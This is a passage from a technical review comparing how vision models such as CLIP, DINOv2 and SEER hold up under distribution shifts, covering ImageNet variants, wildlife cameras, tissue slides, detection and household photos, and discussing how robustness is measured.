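Near-copies clearly aren't the main source of CLIP's accuracy on any of these tests. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the researchers' procedure removes similar sketches of dogs from the training data but leaves sketches of cats. They left open whether CLIP might combine what it learned from those with what it learned from photos of dogs.

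Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that even after pruning for all the test sets together, at least 6.4% of the images were renditions. When they trained on photos only, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. At every training-set size they compared, from 4 to 57 million images, the photo-only model was only about 40% as accurate on most of the rendition sets as a model trained on a random sample. More photos of the same kind therefore seem unlikely to close the gap.

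Photos still helped models recognise drawings, since models that had started with more photos needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the researchers didn't control which objects appeared in each collection. Some classes may be common in LAION's drawings but rare in its photos, and a photo-only model would then do badly on them for reasons unrelated to style.

#### What this implies for diversity as a cause

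A diverse collection may include more of the kinds of image that later appear in the tests, or its variety may teach a model to handle kinds it has never seen. The two studies strongly support the first possibility for drawings. They give little support to the second, since training on 57 million varied web photos left CLIP's robustness to renditions much closer to that of an ImageNet classifier.

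There is some evidence for the second meaning. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on several styles of image did better on a style missing from their training data than models trained almost entirely on photos. Training on several styles may teach a model to ignore style in a way that training on many photos doesn't.

On new photos, the evidence that diverse training data improves robustness depends more on the choice of reference. The photo-only CLIP kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which is consistent with a benefit from varied photos. But that robustness was measured against ImageNet accuracy, and the gains on ImageNet-V2 disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second reference.

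All of these pruning experiments used CLIP. Counting the drawings in JFT, Instagram or LVD-142M would show whether the same explanation fits DINOv2's weakness on ImageNet-R and the JFT models' strength there. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifier for separating photos from renditions could be used for this, but only the companies that built the datasets have the images.

### Linear probes and zero-shot use

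Because fitting to ImageNet lowers effective robustness, comparing zero-shot models with linear probes favours image-text models and label classifiers over image-only models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured effective robustness without the ImageNet variants. It sorted the photos in each class by how strongly they show misleading cues, such as a typical background, and compared accuracy on the photos with the strongest and weakest cues. Fitting a linear classifier to a frozen CLIP backbone on ImageNet significantly lowered effective robustness on this test too. Since the backbone didn't change, the new classifier must have relied more on these cues.

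But part of the apparent damage from fine-tuning again depends on the reference. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their LAION models on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only reference, average effective robustness was 6.0 points for the zero-shot models and −1.3 for the fine-tuned ones. With both references, it was 0.0 and 2.0 respectively, but the change varied by test set. Effective robustness rose from −1.1 to +7.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and fell from +1.8 to −2.3 on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet loss also appeared in the YFCC models, so it is the most convincing evidence that fitting to ImageNet actually harms robustness.

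Using the same ImageNet probe for every model removes the most obvious unfairness, but it probably understates the robustness of both families. EVA-CLIP-18B and DINOv2's ViT-L both scored lower on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet with a probe than zero-shot, and by similar amounts, so these examples don't show that the probe clearly favors either family.

### Image resolution

Resolution also helps different models in different comparisons. Larger images gave CLIP an advantage over the zero-shot JFT classifiers on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. *DINOv3*'s common test uses an equal number of patches for each model, which is fair in terms of computation but suits backbones trained on large images better than those trained on small ones, such as EVA-CLIP-18B.

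No published comparison covers all the main model families at several resolutions. Until one does, a gap of a few points on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet between models with different input sizes is weak evidence about their training data or objectives. ImageNet-V2 is safer for such comparisons, since changing the resolution barely affected the EVA models' scores on it.

### ImageNet-A's selection against ResNet-50

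ImageNet-A is also biased by how its photos were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues removed a photo if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers recognised it or gave more than 15% confidence to the correct class. Some of the remaining photos are hard for any model, while others are misclassified only by those networks or similar ones.

If two classifiers are each right on 76% of photos and their errors are unrelated, removing every photo the first gets right lowers its score to 0% but leaves the second at 76%, although neither is better. The effect is smaller for real classifiers because they share many errors, but ordinary ImageNet models share more errors with a ResNet-50 than CLIP does.

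*LCA-on-the-Line* reports results for two networks that suggest the effect is large. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 73.3% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 57.9% on ImageNet and 21.8% on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, whose developers didn't filter photos by a classifier's errors, CLIP's lead was 8 points, compared with 20 on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-A's filter therefore favours models trained on other data over ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It doesn't clearly favour models trained on captions, since DINOv2 beats OpenCLIP on ImageNet-A when both use a linear probe. Andreassen and colleagues found that a JFT classifier's errors became more like those of ordinary models as it learned ImageNet, so fitting a model to ImageNet may put it at a slight disadvantage. The bend that Taori and colleagues put in their ImageNet-A baseline can't correct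 for differences in which photos each model family gets wrong. The two-reference results from Shi and colleagues don't include ImageNet-A.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) more broadly criticize researchers for typically building robustness tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. A test built around CLIP's weaknesses would instead be biased against CLIP.

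## Shifts beyond the ImageNet variants

The five ImageNet variants share ImageNet's classes. Other tasks can show whether the differences between model families hold more widely. The tests below cover wildlife camera photos, tissue slides, computer-rendered objects, street scenes and household photos from around the world.

### Wildlife cameras and the amount of pretraining data

iWildCam consists of photos of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild. One test set comes from the same cameras as the training photos, on different days, and another comes from cameras in new places. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on iWildCam do much better at new cameras than networks trained from scratch with the same score at familiar ones.

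Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tried to find out which property of the pretraining data causes this. They changed one property at a time, fine-tuned several convolutional networks on about 130,000 iWildCam photos, and checked whether effective robustness changed. Their score weights rare and common species equally.

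| Property | Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 25,000 ImageNet photos instead of 1.28 million | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| Quantity | 5,000 photos | About the same as training from scratch |
| Label detail | 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
| Label detail | 5 very broad classes | Lower, but above training from scratch |
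| Subject | Only objects instead of only animals | Same |
| Number of classes | Four times as many classes, with a quarter as many photos of each | Same |
| Variety within a class | 4 subclasses instead of 12, with the same number of photos | Same |
| Source | Plant and animal photos from iNaturalist | About the same |
| Source | Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

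The quantity of pretraining data had the largest effect, while its variety made almost no difference. Pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, even though the final task was to recognise animals. Label detail mattered somewhat, and Ramanujan and colleagues name it and quantity as the two influential factors. It mattered more on a second shift, where networks were trained on infographics and tested on sketches. There, merging ImageNet's labels into 232 classes removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining.

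The iWildCam results seem to contradict the view that varied training images cause CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues argued that the distribution of the images matters and their number does not, and these results suggest roughly the opposite. However, the two studies varied different things. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly changed variety within one photo collection, for example by including fewer breeds of dog. They didn't compare photos with a mixture of photos and drawings, the kind of variety that mattered most for CLIP on ImageNet-R.

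The effect of quantity may also be limited to fairly small datasets. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs, and all had about the same effective robustness on iWildCam as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photos. In a separate zero-shot test, increasing CLIP's training data from 10 million to 100 million pairs didn't noticeably change its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' findings. A network may need a certain number of images to learn useful general features, after which more images of the same kind raise accuracy without adding robustness.

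The CLIP result is a more serious problem for the varied-images explanation. CLIP's training images were far more varied than ImageNet's and came with captions, but neither the variety nor the captions gave it an advantage on images from new cameras after fine-tuning. Either the variety of web images doesn't help with this shift, or fine-tuning removes the benefit.

Pretraining doesn't always improve robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained networks on one style of image from DomainNet, which includes photos, sketches and infographics, and tested them on another. For most pairs of styles, networks pretrained on ImageNet were no more robust than networks trained from scratch.

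### Learning from few labelled examples

iWildCam is also one of three datasets that Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used to study training with few labels. (This is a different team from the one that built SWAG.) The other two are ImageNet and Camelyon, which contains small images of tissue that may or may not include a tumour. Camelyon's shifted test images come from a different hospital. The researchers used between 1 and about 13 labelled images per class for ImageNet, about 1,400 to 26,000 images in total for iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 for Camelyon.

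The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/16 backbones, averaged over the three amounts of training data. Each cell gives accuracy on familiar test images, then on shifted ones. For ImageNet, the second number is the average over the five variants. All rows except the zero-shot one are for a classifier trained on a frozen backbone. MSN is an image-only method that matches a partly hidden view of an image to a complete one.

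| Backbone | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| Full-ImageNet labels | – | 16.8 / 16.9 | 85.2 / 81.1 |
| ImageNet labels | – | 22.3 / 18.6 | 83.4 / 83.2 |
| MSN, ImageNet images | 61.4 / 22.8 | 24.8 / 19.7 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| DINO, ImageNet images | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

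CLIP was the most accurate on the ImageNet variants, but DINO beat it on both specialised datasets, by 0.7 points at new cameras and 7 points at the new hospital. Self-supervision alone doesn't explain the hospital result, because the backbone trained on ImageNet labels came within about a point of DINO, while MSN, which is also self-supervised, was more than 5 points behind. Singh and colleagues found that self-supervised transformers generally did better than self-supervised convolutional networks and label-trained models, but that no backbone was best on all three datasets. The best model size also varied, with a smaller DINO beating the larger one on Camelyon.

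On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness was +8.5 points against a baseline fitted to ImageNet-pretrained models, but its accuracy at new cameras was 23.2 points below that of an MSN model trained on all the labels. This is another case where effective robustness needs to be reported with a second measure. On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP did little better than guessing between the two classes. The baseline is also unreliable there, because accuracy at familiar hospitals explained only half the variation in accuracy at the new one.

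Averaging the weights of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned CLIP model was the only method tested that improved robustness fairly consistently across the datasets and amounts of training data. With all the labels, its accuracy under shift was 4.8 points higher than the same MSN model's on iWildCam and 14.2 points higher on Camelyon. A backbone that does poorly zero-shot can therefore still be a good starting point for a robust classifier.

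### From rendered images to real ones

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, in *Battle of the Backbones*, compared a wider range of publicly available models in more than 1,500 training runs. To combine results from different tests, they converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average backbone. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on the full ImageNet's labels, ranked first overall for classification under shift. SwinV2-Base, a transformer trained on the same labels, came second, and a CLIP ViT-B trained on LAION-2B came third.

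This ranking doesn't show that labels are better than captions or image-only training. The two leading models differ from CLIP in network design as well as in training. Goldblum and colleagues attribute label-trained backbones' success mainly to their larger pretraining datasets, and report that self-supervised models did better on classification when the datasets were similar in size. The comparison also leaves out DINOv2 and nearly all backbones larger than ConvNeXt-Base.

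Six of the pretrained backbones in the study share the ViT-B design, which makes them easier to compare. The table gives their accuracy on two ImageNet variants and on VisDA, where a network is trained on computer renderings of 12 kinds of object and tested on real photos.

| ViT-B pretraining | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | VisDA, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-ImageNet labels, then ImageNet labels | 43.2 | 74.0 | 65.6 |
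| ImageNet labels | 14.9 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| DINO, ImageNet images | 35.3 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| MoCo-v3, ImageNet images | 32.6 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet images | 36.2 | 73.5 | 48.9 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 46.6 | 75.4 | 46.1 |

CLIP ranks first on both ImageNet variants and last on VisDA. The training settings may explain the VisDA result, rather than captions being a poor preparation for learning from renderings. Goldblum and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model on VisDA, although they had found that CLIP did best on ImageNet with a rate ten times lower. A CLIP ResNet-50 scored 22.0% on VisDA, the same as a randomly initialised ResNet-50, which suggests that the high rate destroyed what CLIP had learned.

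#### Object detection

The ranking of backbones changed again when the task was detecting cars in street scenes. The detectors were trained on images from a video game and tested on images of real streets. The best backbone was a ConvNeXt-Base trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ahead of the same network trained on the full ImageNet. Plain vision transformers did badly, but Goldblum and colleagues note that they need adapted training for detection.

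DINOv3 shows that a plain vision transformer can do very well at object detection. Its developers froze the 7-billion-parameter backbone and trained a 100-million-parameter detector on top. They tested it on COCO, a standard detection dataset, and on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of objects under six types of shift. They measured performance by mean average precision, which rewards both correct labels and accurate boxes.

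| Backbone | Backbone training during detection | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Frozen | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| PEspatial | Fine-tuned | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| EVA-02 | Fine-tuned | 65.4 | 63.7 |

PEspatial is a version of Perception Encoder trained further to copy a segmentation model's features. DINOv3's lead over it grows from 0.3 points on COCO to 2.4 on COCO-O, so higher accuracy on ordinary images probably doesn't explain all of its lead on COCO-O. Image-only training is one possible cause, and size is another, since DINOv3 has over three times as many parameters as PEspatial and more than 20 times as many as EVA-02. Keeping DINOv3's weights frozen could also have helped, because fine-tuning often reduces robustness in classifiers.

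#### Corrupted images and old photographs

Linear probes rank somewhat differently on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions than on natural shifts. DINOv3 has the lowest corruption error, at 19.6, followed by Perception Encoder at 22.7 and DINOv2 at 24.1. SigLIP 2 has an error of 30.0, although it was more accurate than DINOv2 on all five ImageNet variants.

The families differ even more on AmsterTime, which tests matching old archive photos of Amsterdam to modern street views using the backbone's features, without training a classifier. DINOv3 scored 56.5 and DINOv2 48.9, compared with 23.1 for Perception Encoder and 15.5 for SigLIP 2. One possible reason is that the task requires recognising a particular building, and captions often don't distinguish one building from another. But DINOv2's training data also included many landmark photos, and Franca, another image-only model, scored only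 21.1. The DINO models' advantage may therefore depend on their training images as well as on the lack of captions.

### Household objects around the world

Dollar Street tests a shift that matters more directly to users, from ImageNet's mostly Western photos to homes across many countries and income levels. It contains about 16,000 photos of everyday objects from 289 homes in 54 countries, labeled with household income. A stove or a toothbrush can look quite different in a poor home and a rich one.

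Goyal and colleagues tested whether SEER's training on random Instagram photos from around the world helped. They took SEER and a network trained with ImageNet labels, and fine-tuned both on 127,000 photos from 108 relevant classes in the full ImageNet. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five.

| Backbone | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
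|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 48.3 | 67.2 | 77.9 | 54.2 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 76.2 |
| SEER, same network design | 59.5 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 66.0 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |

SEER was more accurate than the ImageNet network for every group. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvement was largest for low-income homes, at 23% for the smaller SEER, compared with 10% for high-income homes. The gains were closer in percentage points, at 11.2 for low-income homes and 8.1 for high-income ones. But SEER made 37% fewer errors on high-income homes and only 22% fewer on low-income ones. The gain was also slightly larger for high-income homes on the logit scale used for effective robustness. SEER is clearly better at recognising objects in poor homes, but these results don't clearly show that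 it is more robust to differences in income.

The bigger SEER was still 27 points less accurate for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and its larger size barely improved accuracy for low-income homes or for Africa. We also can't tell how much of SEER's gain came from its photos, because the ImageNet network differed in both images and training objective. Testing the SwAV model trained on ImageNet would have separated these two effects, but Goyal and colleagues didn't include it.

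SWAG's accuracy also differed widely between countries on Dollar Street. Its developers then tested it on a private collection of millions of photos from 15 countries, and its accuracy was between 65% and 70% in every country. Both results could be right, because Dollar Street has only about five homes per country on average and deliberately includes very poor households, which may be rare in the private collection. Similar accuracy across countries can therefore hide large differences between rich and poor homes within them.

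### Unfamiliar images and biased training data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) offer a reason why pretraining helps a lot with some shifts and little with others. They distinguish failures on images unlike any in the fine-tuning data, such as night photos after training on day photos, from failures caused by a misleading pattern in that data. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model can learn to use the setting as a clue and then fail on outdoor cats, even though it has seen some. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with the first kind of failure but not the second.

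They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Suppose the training inputs vary only in certain directions, which form a subspace W. For example, if every photo was taken in daylight, no input varies in the direction that represents darkness. Training changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so it can't change the part of the weights that lies outside W. The final weights are

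w_final = w_data + P·w_start

where w_data lies in W and depends only on the training data, w_start is the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of them perpendicular to W. Pretraining sets w_start, so it can affect predictions for night photos. For inputs within W, the training data alone determines the predictions, including any bias. The proof assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, and deep networks needn't behave in the same way.

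#### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two kinds of shift, one involving bias in the training data and the other involving unfamiliar images. In one test of bias, they gave the training images a colour tint linked to the class, then removed the link in the test images. In a test of unfamiliar images, they turned the test images upside down. They fine-tuned CLIP and a label-trained transformer in three ways. Both models had substantial effective robustness to the unfamiliar images, but almost none to a misleading tint or a change in how common each class was.

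They then tested 55 existing pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, on natural shifts. A classifier divided the shifted images into those that could have come from ImageNet and those that looked different. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models' effective robustness was much higher on the images that looked different. On ImageNet-V2, none of the 55 exceeded 1.80 points of effective robustness, including one pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

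This fits the results for the JFT, Instagram and DINO models, which, after fitting to ImageNet, had large gains on renditions but at most about 1.6 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 contains the same kind of photos as ImageNet, so it has little unfamiliar content that pretraining could help with. The rule doesn't apply to zero-shot models because they have no fine-tuning data to pick up biases from, though they can still have biases from pretraining.

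#### Removing the bias from the data

If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, combining them should work better than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, using test images from later years and measuring accuracy in the worst-performing region. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP network improved robustness, and so did retraining the final layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both gave the best result.

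A second experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, to classify hair as blond or not. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue and misclassify blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The researchers then made a set of 64 images, all of women, by pairing each original photo with a copy in which only the hair colour had changed. CLIP fine-tuned on these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, although it had seen no men during fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on edited images also became more robust, but needed many more of them to approach CLIP's accuracy. This approach takes little effort when researchers already know the bias. It is harder to apply to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and many possible misleading backgrounds.
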